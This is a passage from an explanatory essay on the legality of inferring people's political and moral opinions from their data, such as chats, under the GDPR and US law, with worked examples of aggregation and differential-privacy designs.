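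The VwGH went a little further, holding that indirect evidence of a political opinion is enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise it. It also rejected the company's argument that only some combinations of high and low ratings reveal anything about a person's politics. Rejecting every party, or caring about none of them, is also a political attitude, and others may treat a person worse for it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by showing that its model's estimates were uncertain for most people, or that it rated them as indifferent.

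Both courts thought Article 9 was clear enough to decide without asking the CJEU. In a separate case against Facebook, the Supreme Court (OGH) did ask whether Article 9 covers data that let a company filter people by political conviction, but it withdrew the question after *Meta Platforms*. The CJEU has therefore never ruled directly on a political opinion that a company computed. Given its reasoning in *Lindenapotheke*, it would probably agree with the Austrian courts, but that case concerned hay fever tablets, so its reasoning may not fully apply to party affinities.

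### One man's claim for damages

The claimant had asked the company what data it held on him. According to OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Preliminary Questions Referred To ECJ* (2021), he learned that it had marked him as likely to favour the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ). He found this insulting and shameful, and asked the court for an injunction and €1,000.

The courts granted the injunction even though the company had deleted the rating and had not passed it on, because it could produce the rating again. That reasoning suggests that deleting a prediction after one second does not make it harmless.

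The Austrian courts refused the claimant the €1,000 because his distress was not serious enough. In a submission to the CJEU, the privacy group noyb (2022) pointed out that those courts had themselves found that storing the data left him annoyed, angry and offended. It argued that only the EU legislature could add a minimum level of seriousness to the GDPR. The CJEU largely agreed in May 2023 (C-300/21). According to Constangy's *European Court of Justice rules on compensation and right to access*, claimants must show that a breach caused actual damage to receive compensation, but the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. National courts set the amount under their own rules.

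So a company can break the law by guessing someone's politics and still owe that person no compensation. The claimant could at least describe his anger, but a woman who never learns that a model has guessed her view on assisted dying would struggle to show any damage. She would depend mostly on regulators to enforce the law.

In a second Austrian case that Constangy describes, another person went to court to find out more. The CJEU held that the company had to tell people which specific organisations had received their data, unless it could not identify those organisations or the request was clearly unfounded or excessive.

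### The fine

The fine took almost seven years to settle. The EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019) gives the original sum as €18 million and shows that the fine also covered the company's use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house. The Federal Administrative Court cancelled the fine in 2020 because of a formal error by the data protection authority. Mondaq's *Developments in Austrian case law* points out that the cancellation did not contradict the court's view that the affinities were unlawful.

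The VwGH later overturned the cancellation, and the case went through the courts again. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes the final ruling. The company had created affinities for about 2.2 million people and sold some of that data. The judges confirmed that the affinities were special category data and that the company had been grossly negligent. They upheld the €13 million fine, about €6 for each person profiled, and accepted that it could be calculated from the revenue of the whole corporate group, not just the unlawful business.

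The company's data protection manager and data protection officer had reviewed the affinities with the departments involved. They wrongly concluded that the figures were not personal data, so they never asked whether Article 9 applied. The VwGH (2026) held that this review did not excuse the company from gross negligence but did count in its favour when the fine was set. The judges applied a standard from EU law that depends on whether a company *could* have known that its conduct was unlawful.

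That standard makes the same reasoning risky for other developers. In 2017 a company could find respectable lawyers who thought that a group's average, written beside a person's name, was not information about that person. After two rulings from the VwGH and one from the Supreme Court, a company would find it much harder to claim that it could not have known otherwise.

### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

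Many lawyers worry that this reading of Article 9 has no limit. After *OT*, Roccia asked in *A view from Brussels* how far the judgment's reasoning would extend, and noted that comparison and deduction do not always lead to the truth. A first name can suggest a religion, a street can suggest how its residents vote, and a mention of Tesla can hint at the writer's politics. If all such data reveal political opinions, a shop's mailing list and a forum about electric cars need an Article 9 exception, and most organisations that hold such data are breaking the law. Solove makes the same complaint about sensitive-data laws in general.

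Austria's Supreme Court gave a partial answer in the Austrian Post case. It agreed that data do not become sensitive merely because somebody could draw vague conclusions from them. But the claimant was complaining about the rating the company had produced from his address, his sex and anonymous polls, rather than about those sources themselves. On this approach, a guess such as "probably votes FPÖ" is sensitive as soon as someone writes it beside a name, even though a street name remains ordinary data.

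That distinction works well for Austrian Post but does not settle how to treat the data used to make the guess. The court expressly left open whether a company already breaches Article 9 when it processes harmless details, such as an address, to work out someone's politics. The VwGH's average outsider test does not settle this either, because nobody has decided whether the average outsider may use a language model. A model might find political opinions in a year of messages about gardening where an average reader would find none. If the outsider may use one, the protected category will grow as models improve, without any change in the law.

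A bolder reply is that the broad definition is acceptable because Article 9 has exceptions that allow sensitive data to be used. If a company's records really do expose people's politics, the company should have to rely on one of those exceptions. This argument is persuasive for a company that has built a political profile, but much less so for a plumber with a list of customers' surnames, who has no practical way to get explicit consent for an inference he has no interest in making.

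### The UK regulator's test

Britain kept the wording of Article 9 when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020, including *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. Guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator, sets a narrower test. Whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and on whether the organisation draws it deliberately. If an organisation can infer the trait with reasonable certainty, the data probably count. An educated guess does not count, even if it is right, unless the organisation uses it to treat someone differently.

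The ICO's guidance uses surnames as an example. Many surnames are associated with a religion or an ethnic group, but the ICO thinks it would be wrong to treat every customer database as special category data for that reason. An organisation that used surnames to pick out members of a religion, however, would be processing special category data.

Each entry on a list of people flagged for a rare opinion is a poor guess, so a company could use the part of the test about certainty to argue that its list is not sensitive because its model is inaccurate. An employer could still turn away everyone on the list. This problem does not arise under the Austrian reasoning, in which the law protects people from the consequences of an assumed opinion, whether or not the assumption is right.

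In its guidance on AI, the ICO says that an inference is likely to be special category data if an organisation intends to infer the trait or to treat someone differently because of it. A company that builds a classifier for political opinions intends to infer them, so the classifier's guesses are likely to be special category data.

This appears to conflict with *Meta Platforms*, in which the CJEU held that a company's aims are irrelevant. That ruling prevents a company from excusing itself by saying that it never wanted the sensitive information its data reveal, but it does not obviously prevent a court from treating deliberate inference as a sign that the data reveal something. On this reading, the British and European tests give the same result for companies that set out to predict opinions, and differ mainly for companies that hold suggestive data and do nothing with them.

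### Whether a moral view is a philosophical belief

The Austrian ratings concerned political parties, so they were clearly political. A developer that wants an assistant to reflect the public's values will often be guessing at moral views instead. Article 9 lists "political opinions" and "religious or philosophical beliefs" but does not mention morality.

The European Court of Human Rights interpreted similar words in *Campbell and Cosans* (1982), in which two Scottish mothers objected to corporal punishment at their sons' schools. The court held that a "conviction" is more than an opinion or an idea, and must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. The mothers' objection met this standard, even though it concerned a single moral question rather than a whole system of thought. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a British employment appeal judge drew on the same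 standard to hold that a man's belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could be a philosophical belief.

In *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), Diane Pretty, who was paralysed by motor neurone disease, wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The court did not doubt the firmness of her views, but it held that not every opinion or conviction is a belief protected by freedom of religion and belief, and her claim failed on that point.

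The German text of the GDPR also points towards a narrow reading. Its term for philosophical beliefs, *weltanschauliche Überzeugungen*, suggests convictions that are part of a whole worldview. A lifelong commitment to the sanctity of life would qualify, but a user's impression that chatbots should be gentle with the dying probably would not.

However, there is a good reason not to apply these standards directly to data protection. The human rights cases concern when people may demand that a state or an employer accommodate their convictions, so it makes sense to ask how serious those convictions are. Article 9 of the GDPR is meant to protect people from what others might do if they learn, or assume, what those people think. A Catholic hospital might reject a nurse for a casual remark in favour of assisted dying as readily as for a settled philosophy. On the Austrian courts' reasoning, the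 depth of her belief should matter less than the risk that someone will hold it against her.

That point may not need settling for assisted dying. Parliaments debate and vote on whether it should be legal, so a view on that question is a political opinion, a term the Supreme Court read broadly. An "opinion" also requires less conviction than a "belief". In some cases the guess would reveal religion as well, for instance when a model labels a parish writer an opponent of assisted dying because of her messages about Mass.

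Moral views that no legislature is debating are less clearly protected. An assistant's developer might want to predict whether users think it wrong to read a teenager's diary, or to lie to a grandmother about her cooking. Such a view is not obviously political, nor is it weighty enough to count as a philosophical belief. A prediction of it would still be personal data, but might get no special protection, however much the person wanted to keep the view private.

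### The assisted-dying developer

A million predictions, each linked to a user's account, are personal data because each one assesses a user, for example as 70 per cent likely to favour legal assisted dying. In *Nowak*, the CJEU treated content, purpose and effect as alternative ways for information to relate to a person, so it is enough that the content of each prediction concerns one user. The developer could object that, unlike Austrian Post, it treats nobody differently and wants only an average. That weakens the case on purpose and effect, two of the criteria that the Federal Administrative Court used, but not on content.

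The GDPR's definition of processing has no minimum duration, so producing a prediction counts as processing personal data even if the developer's software deletes it within a second. Quick deletion does reduce the risk of a leak, and a regulator might take it into account when setting a fine.

The predictions very probably reveal political opinions too. The developer has two arguments against this, but neither looks strong enough. The better one is that it never shows the predictions to anyone, whereas Austrian Post sold its ratings to political parties, which the VwGH relied on when it rejected the company's claim that its purpose was harmless. But the VwGH asked whether the data could expose people to discrimination in the abstract, not whether anyone had yet discriminated. The developer might also argue that it asks only how an assistant should behave, and that someone can favour legal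 assisted dying and still want a chatbot to keep quiet about it. But most outsiders who saw that a user was "likely to favour explaining the options" would assume they knew where that user stood. The developer would also have trouble under the ICO's test, because it draws the inference on purpose.

The developer may face difficulties before it makes any prediction. The chats probably include many plain statements of political opinion, and people who ask for help with a eulogy often describe a parent's illness. Under *Meta Platforms*, it does not matter that the illness is the parent's and not the user's, but the GDPR covers only living people, so the protection may end with the parent's death. If the developer collects millions of chats in one batch and cannot separate out the sensitive ones at that point, the same judgment puts the entire batch under Article 9.

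The 2,000 survey respondents' answers are political opinions in the ordinary sense, and the developer can ask for explicit consent when it surveys them. If it then uses their answers and census totals to estimate opinion among older Catholics, as a pollster would, it produces something like the election analyses that the VwGH distinguished from the postal company's ratings. The developer needs a separate exception for the million predictions, which cover people it chose because it had not asked them anything.

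## What the law lets an AI developer do with inferred opinions

The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that users' own interests do not override. The million predictions in the assisted-dying example are very probably special category data, so the developer also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). Most of these concern matters such as medical care, employment law and court cases, but the developer could plausibly try the exceptions for explicit consent, data that people have made public themselves, and research and statistics.

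### Explicit consent

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the user. For example, she could tick a box beside a sentence saying that the developer will estimate her moral and political views from her chats and use them to decide how the assistant discusses those subjects. Accepting terms of service that mention "improving our models" is not enough, because she has not agreed to that use. The developer must also let her refuse without penalty and withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

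Consent is the exception that best suits a commercial model, but relying on it removes much of the reason for predicting opinions, because many of the people who ignore surveys will also ignore a consent request. If 200,000 of the million users agree, the developer still has to estimate what the other 800,000 think from a self-selected group. The developer could also have asked users about assisted dying on the same screen as the consent request, instead of predicting their answers.

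Asking a user for consent has one advantage over asking for her opinion, since a single yes could cover many later questions. But the broader the request, the harder it is to call the consent specific. A user can also consent only for herself. If she tells the assistant that her sister walked out of church over the bishop's letter on assisted dying, her consent does not let the developer record a view for her sister.

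### Opinions that people have made public

Article 9(2)(e) allows the use of data that a person has "manifestly made public". A private chat is not public, so a developer cannot rely on this exception for the million users. The exception matters more to a developer that trains on forum posts.

The CJEU takes a narrow view of the exception for data that people have made public themselves. In *Meta Platforms*, it held that people make nothing public by visiting a website, and that clicking a "Like" button counts only if they had knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited audience. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the court held that this did not entitle Meta to personalise advertising using other data about his sexual orientation gathered from outside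 websites and apps.

If someone posts under her own name that the law on assisted dying is cruel, she has made that opinion public, and a developer may count it. If she posts only photographs of a First Communion, she has made her churchgoing public but not her view on assisted dying, so the exception probably does not cover a prediction of that view. Rumbold and Wilson reach much the same conclusion about the moral right to privacy.

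### Research and statistics

Article 9(2)(j) allows processing for scientific research and statistics only if it is necessary and rests on an EU or national law that contains safeguards. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows such processing without consent if the organisation's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Article 89 also requires researchers to use as little personal data as they can, and to work without identifying people wherever that would achieve the same purpose.

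The GDPR's treatment of statistics fits the developer's plan well. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, statistical work produces aggregate data, and nobody may use that data, or the personal data behind it, to support decisions about a particular person. The developer wants an average, and a rule that applies equally to all users is not a decision about any one of them. The developer would lose this argument if it softened the assistant's answers for users it predicted were opponents.

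Necessity is the harder condition to meet. The developer would have to explain why it needs a million individual predictions when it could survey 2,000 people, weight their answers by group and pay for a follow-up. If its predictions were no better than Peng and colleagues' digital stand-ins, surveying fewer than a hundred more people would help as much, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the company did not do that. The developer's best reply would be that the chats correct for the absence of people who never answer surveys, but it would need evidence that they do.

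Scientific research has a broad meaning under the GDPR, which includes privately funded work and technological development. A company that recruited volunteers, predicted their moral views, checked the predictions with them and published the results would be doing research. Using the same method to set a rule for a product looks more like running the business than research.

Pending changes to the GDPR might blur this line. The Commission's proposed definition of research, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), includes work that applies existing knowledge in new ways and allows research to also further a commercial interest. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that a wider definition could let companies present commercial AI development as research. The Council of the EU's *Mandate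 for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would let private companies do research and apply the results commercially, but they would have to justify calling the work research case by case, based on its objective features. Even under a broad definition, the developer would still need a national law that satisfies Article 9(2)(j).

A legislature could also authorise opinion prediction under a separate exception for substantial public interest, but Spain's experience suggests that the law would have to specify the public interest it serves and the safeguards that apply. In 2018 Spain's parliament allowed political parties to collect data on people's political opinions for their campaigns. The Constitutional Court struck the provision down the following year because parliament had specified neither.

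### What a person can do about a predicted view

The woman who has told nobody that she opposes assisted dying has several rights over a prediction of her view. She can use most of them only if she learns that the developer makes such predictions, and the developer should disclose this in its privacy notice.

Her right of access entitles her to a copy of her data, including inferences. But if the software deletes each prediction within a second, there will be nothing to copy by the time she asks. The Commission has also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could threaten research that depends on these requests, such as Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's memories. According to EDRi, the Council's February draft instead required a company to show that the person had an abusive intention.

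A user can also ask the developer to correct inaccurate data, but it is unclear when a probability is inaccurate. If 100 users each have a 70 per cent chance of favouring legal assisted dying and the model is well calibrated, about 30 of them oppose it, even though their scores are not wrong. The Article 29 Working Party discussed a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group prone to heart disease. It said the profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, but he may add a statement of his own to it. A user who did the same would have to disclose the opinion she wanted to hide.

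If the developer relies on a legitimate interest to use a person's data, she can object for reasons relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Giving her reasons might reveal her view again. An opt-out that requires no reasons would avoid this, and the Council of the EU's June draft mentions an unconditional right to object as one safeguard that companies training AI could offer.

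Erasing one person's predicted opinion hardly affects the rule, because deleting one prediction out of a million changes the average by at most about 0.0001 percentage points. An erasure request also leaves the developer's model in place, although the European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that regulators can order a company to delete a model it developed with unlawfully processed data.

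Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right would matter if a hospital rejected job applicants because of their predicted views. But a rule for how an assistant talks to all its users is not a decision about the woman, so she would have little legal means to contest it, even if the developer had inferred her opinion wrongly.

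### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that these weaknesses all arise because data protection law mainly regulates the data that go into an analysis and gives people much less control over the conclusions. In *YS* (2014), for example, the CJEU held that officials' legal analysis of an immigrant's residence application was not personal data, so he had no right to see it. In *Nowak*, the court later took a broader view of personal data but still tied the rights of access and correction to the purpose for which the data were collected, so an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to improve his answers.

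They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the company's purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

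The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The developer in the assisted-dying case would have to defend using a eulogy or a message about Mass as evidence of someone's morals. It would also have to report how often its guesses are right compared with guesses based on age and religion alone. That would be valuable because there seems to be no published test of such guesses. It is less clear whether the plan counts as high-risk, because how a chatbot discusses a difficult subject may not be an "important decision" in the way that a decision about a loan or a job is.

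The proposed right has not been added to the GDPR. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in a 2020 article that the GDPR's accuracy requirement can already apply to opinions about people, which would make part of the new right unnecessary. Mainz defends inference from legitimately obtained information, which implies that the right goes too far. Companies would also object to disclosing their methods, and Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that regulators would have to balance the right against trade secrets and the freedom to run a business.

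Much of the proposal depends on what counts as "acceptable", which it leaves for someone to decide. People who agree about how reliable a prediction is may still disagree about whether a woman's churchgoing is a fair basis for guessing her view on assisted dying. The reliability test also doesn't protect her if the model is good, since the most accurate inference exposes her most. She would have to rely on the first two questions, where the standard is vaguest.

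### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission published the pending changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. A draft that leaked earlier that month reportedly went further on sensitive data, limiting most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a trait. Under that draft, a partner's name, as in the *OT* case, would have lost Article 9 protection. Lawyers could still have argued over whether the article covered a file that states "likely opponent of assisted dying", but the messages used to infer that opinion would mostly have fallen outside it.

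The Commission dropped that idea. Its published amendments keep the basic prohibition in Article 9 and add exceptions, including one for AI. Under the Council of the EU's February text, a company developing or operating an AI system would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found some in its training data or model, it would have to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, the company would instead have to stop the data from affecting outputs or reaching anyone else.

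No filter can find every political remark in billions of pages, so a strict reading of the *Meta Platforms* ruling on mixed batches of data might make it unlawful to train almost any large language model on text from the web.

### Why the exception would not cover deliberate inference

The exception may cover a developer that finds stray political remarks in its data, but not one that sets out to predict opinions. A Council of the EU note on the proposal explains that the exception applies only where the company "does not aim to process" sensitive data, and the assisted-dying developer does aim to process it. Even if the exception applied, the developer would have to remove each predicted opinion on finding it and could not use the prediction to shape the assistant's answers, which would defeat the plan.

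The new exception seems not to cover the developer, even if it cares only about the average opinion. The exception's recital excludes cases where sensitive data are "necessary for the purpose of the processing", and the developer's method cannot produce the average without predicting individual users' opinions. Under the recital, companies in such cases must rely on the existing exceptions, including consent and research.

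The Council of the EU's June draft narrowed the exception further, limiting it to "incidental and residual" data and excluding sensitive data that people provide to an AI system while using it. That would appear to rule out using the exception for the chats from which the developer wants to predict opinions. The draft also mentions the AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Those rules are aimed mainly at discrimination and threats to people's rights, so a developer would be stretching them if it treated a model's lean towards one side on assisted dying as bias.

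The exception might allow a developer to train a general-purpose model on text containing incidental political remarks, and the model might learn from that text how people's writing relates to their politics. But anyone who then asked the model to guess a named person's politics would need a separate legal ground.

### The Council's position and Parliament's delay

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text, confirms that the member states kept the exception for sensitive data narrow. It covers only data that are present incidentally, so companies may not collect sensitive data on purpose. They must delete any they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

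The bigger change concerns ordinary personal data. The Commission had proposed a separate article saying companies may rely on a legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's negotiations until the end of June, left out the article but kept a recital making a similar point. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note, explains that singling out one legal basis for one technology might look like a special regime and prejudge how companies should weigh people's interests. The article returned as Article 88bis in the October text, under Ireland's presidency.

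Article 88bis would not make the assisted-dying predictions lawful, because a legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6 and the developer would still need an exception under Article 9. It could matter much more for predictions of moral views that are neither political opinions nor philosophical beliefs, such as whether it is wrong to read a teenager's diary. These may need only a legal basis under Article 6, which the new article would make easier to claim.

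None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a netzpolitik.org news article, Rudl (2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, which would allow talks to begin. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's reported complaints were more about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment than about sensitive data.

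### Arguments about the reform

Supporters say the changes will make the rules easier to follow without weakening people's rights. According to White, Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said they would cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. Some advocates of reform think the Council has done too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council has moved material from the law into recitals and given more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The law firm Noerr warned in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that failing to change the GDPR meaningfully could have significant effects on the AI sector.

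The EU's data protection regulators published a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need for a special article on legitimate interests in AI, wanted the legislators to clarify how far the exception for incidental data extends, and supported a common definition of scientific research. Latvia objected, in comments that the Council of the EU circulated, that an exception for AI alone undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. It is not obvious why an exception should cover a company whose language model retains a political remark but not a newspaper archive whose search index contains the same remark.

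Privacy groups are the most critical. EDRi acknowledges that the safeguards move from prevention to removal to protection, but objects that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems describes the agreement as a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb says companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights whenever AI was involved. KIberblick reads the text differently, noting that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and that people would keep the right to object.

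For inferred opinions, the critics' worry applies more to how much data is available than to the prediction itself. If Article 88bis makes it easier for companies to keep and reuse years of chats, they will have more data from which someone could later predict opinions, even if doing so without an Article 9 exception remained unlawful.

### European bans on particular uses

Other EU laws forbid some uses of inferred opinions even when a company complies with the GDPR. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or certain other traits. Biometric data come from technical analysis of people's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their faces or voices. Michal Kosinski reported in 2021 that a facial recognition algorithm could make this kind of inference,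 telling liberals from conservatives in 72 per cent of pairs of photographs.

The ban depends on the source of the inference. It prohibits a developer from inferring a user's politics from the sound of her voice, but not from a transcript of what she said, even though the transcript may give a more accurate result. Written chats are outside the ban for the same reason.

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. A social network therefore cannot use a user's predicted opinion on assisted dying to choose which advertisements they see. The ban applies only to advertisements on online platforms, so it does not prevent a chatbot from adjusting its answers to suit an opinion it has predicted.

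The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter about campaigns. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the person and must have explicit, separate consent for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with special category data even with consent. These rules would forbid what SCL Elections hoped to do with its scores for American voters, if a company tried it online in Europe. They would not have stopped Austrian Post from helping parties choose whom to send letters, because they cover only online advertising.

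Solove and Mainz would prefer this approach to a general rule against inference, since it targets what companies do with their predictions. Its weakness is that each ban covers only one channel. None applies to a developer that averages a million predicted opinions to write a rule, and none protects the predictions from theft.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so what a developer may do with inferred opinions depends on state law and the company's own promises. California comes closest to treating inferences as personal data in their own right. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, attitudes or likely behavior. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally or based them on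 public information, although the business need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

Other rights in California are weaker. The right to delete covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which seems to leave out what the business inferred about her. The law's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but this is a right to opt out, so someone who didn't know about the predictions would not use it. The GDPR would normally require the developer to have an exception before it started.

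Colorado's privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as religion, health or sexual orientation. A company generally needs consent to make these inferences. For people over 13, it can make them without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, it does not share the data or the inferences, it uses them only for the purpose it disclosed, and it deletes them within 24 hours.

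The assisted-dying developer could easily meet the time limit by deleting each prediction after a second, but the rule also requires it to delete the underlying personal data, which here means the chats. Most people also would not find it obvious that asking for help with a eulogy could contribute to a moral survey. Colorado's list also omits political opinions, so a guess that someone votes Republican would be ordinary data there, though it would be special category data in Austria. The developer would therefore need the exception only if a prediction also indicated something like a user's religion.

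The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's religious views, political activities and medical decisions, drawn from the movements of their phones, and the company settled. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported much of the case but not the charge about inferences. He argued that the law may require consent to collect data but does not limit what someone may infer from lawfully obtained data, a position close to Mainz's principle. Ferguson became the FTC's chair the following month, so the charge is a weak precedent for treating inference itself as unfair.

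The FTC has a firmer basis for acting when a company misleads people about how it gets or uses their data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data it had obtained deceptively, along with any algorithms derived from that data. The company was already bankrupt, but such an order can stop a company from deleting its predictions and then remaking them with the same algorithms.

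The First Amendment could also constrain lawmakers who wanted to go further. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. A company could argue that its estimate of someone's politics is speech too. Courts have upheld many privacy laws since then, so the argument might fail, but an American ban on inferring opinions would have to survive a challenge that the GDPR does not face in the same form.

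## Whether using only aggregates avoids the harm

Most of the laws on inferred opinions protect information about a particular person, so a developer has an obvious reason to keep only totals. An aggregate-only design releases or uses only group totals or averages, never one person's predicted view. The assisted-dying developer could claim to have one, because it wants only a figure such as "62 per cent of users would like the assistant to explain the legal options". But some ways of producing that figure start by guessing the views of each of a million people.

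### Predicting, averaging and deleting

In the simplest design, a model reads one user's chats and estimates the probability that she favours the rule. The software adds that probability to a running total, deletes the individual figure and moves on to the next user. After the last user, it divides the total by the number of users. If the probabilities for three users are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the developer keeps only the average, 0.6.

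If the developer deletes the individual scores after computing the aggregate, a thief who breaks in a month later finds only a single number. Deletion protects less against an employee who watches the program run or a bug that copies every score into an error log, and it doesn't stop the developer from running the model again.

### Adding up scores on users' own devices

A developer can avoid collecting individual scores by sending the model to users' phones. Each phone scores its owner's chats, and the developer receives a total through secure aggregation, a method of adding up numbers without revealing any of them. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical version in 2017.

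Suppose the phones of Ana, Ben and Cara hold the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means a predicted yes. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. The number is 17 for Ana and Ben, 42 for Ana and Cara, and 8 for Ben and Cara.

| Phone | Value | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | + 17 + 42 | 60 |
| Ben | 0 | − 17 + 8 | −9 |
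| Cara | 1 | − 42 − 8 | −49 |

The numbers sent add up to the correct total, 2, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The developer sees that Ana's phone sent 60 but cannot tell whether her value was 1 or 0. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can handle phones that disconnect partway through.

The protection fails if the developer controls the other phones. It could add Ana's value to those of 999 fake users, then subtract the fake values, which it already knows, to recover hers. Most assistants also send chats to the developer's servers, so users would have to trust the developer not to run the same model there.

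### How a total can give someone away

Suppose a developer reports that 412 of 1,000 users in a town agree with a rule. Ana then closes her account, and the next day the developer reports that 411 of 999 agree. Anyone who knows that she left can work out that the system had counted her as agreeing. If the totals are sums of probabilities, subtracting one from the other gives her estimated probability of agreeing, such as 0.7 if the total fell from 412.3 to 411.6.

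Neither deleting the individual scores nor using secure aggregation prevents this, because both totals are correct. A rule against publishing figures for fewer than 50 people would not help either, because both groups are much larger.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), draft guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, contain a similar example about pay. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 between them. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that five of them make up a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

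A single total can reveal each person's opinion when everybody agrees. In another of the guidelines' examples, a company asks staff to rate its culture from 1 to 5 and tells each line manager only how many people chose each score. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows that every member is critical.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a result. It guards against the subtraction by adding random noise to each total. For a count with ε set at 0.1, a standard method adds or subtracts about 10 on average. The two reports might then show 405 and 423, and the difference between them would reveal almost nothing about Ana.

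If noise changes a count by 10 people, the error is a thousandth of a percentage point in a count of a million users, but half the group in a count of 20 older Catholics. The noise therefore barely affects the developer's estimates for the whole public, and most distorts those for the small groups that surveys already cover badly. Noise also cannot hide a view that nearly everyone in a large group shares.

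### Randomised answers

Instead of predicting opinions, a developer can ask for them in a way that lets people deny what they said. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever she thinks.

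About half of the respondents therefore answer truthfully and half at random. The random half produce a "yes" from 25 per cent of all respondents. If *p* is the true share who agree, the observed share should be 0.25 + 0.5*p*. When 40 per cent say "yes", the true share is

$p = \dfrac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.5} = 0.30$

Someone who agrees has a 75 per cent chance of answering "yes", and someone who disagrees has a 25 per cent chance. The first chance is three times the second, so each answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 30 per cent of people agree, a recorded "yes" raises the chance that a particular respondent agrees from 30 to 56 per cent, and a recorded "no" lowers it to 12.5 per cent. Someone who stole the answers would learn something about each respondent, but could not be sure of anyone's view.

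Randomising answers with coin tosses also protects respondents from the developer, because it never receives their true answers, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of 30 per cent, an ordinary survey would usually be within about three percentage points of that share, and a randomised one within about six. To match the ordinary survey, the developer would need about 4.6 times as many people. It also must not ask the same question every week with new coin tosses, because the repeated responses would gradually reveal each respondent's true answer.

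A woman who keeps her view on assisted dying secret might agree to give a randomised answer when she would have refused an ordinary survey. People who never see the invitation would still go uncounted. The developer could include them by having their phones randomise predicted answers, but that would again mean predicting their opinions.

### Simulating a population from what a model has learned about groups

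The remaining design uses no records of individual users. The developer uses a language model to estimate how each demographic group would answer, then weights the estimates by each group's share of the population. This is poststratification with a model in place of respondents. If the model estimates that 30 per cent of older Catholics favour the rule when 40 per cent do, and they make up 15 per cent of the public, this error lowers the overall figure by 1.5 percentage points.

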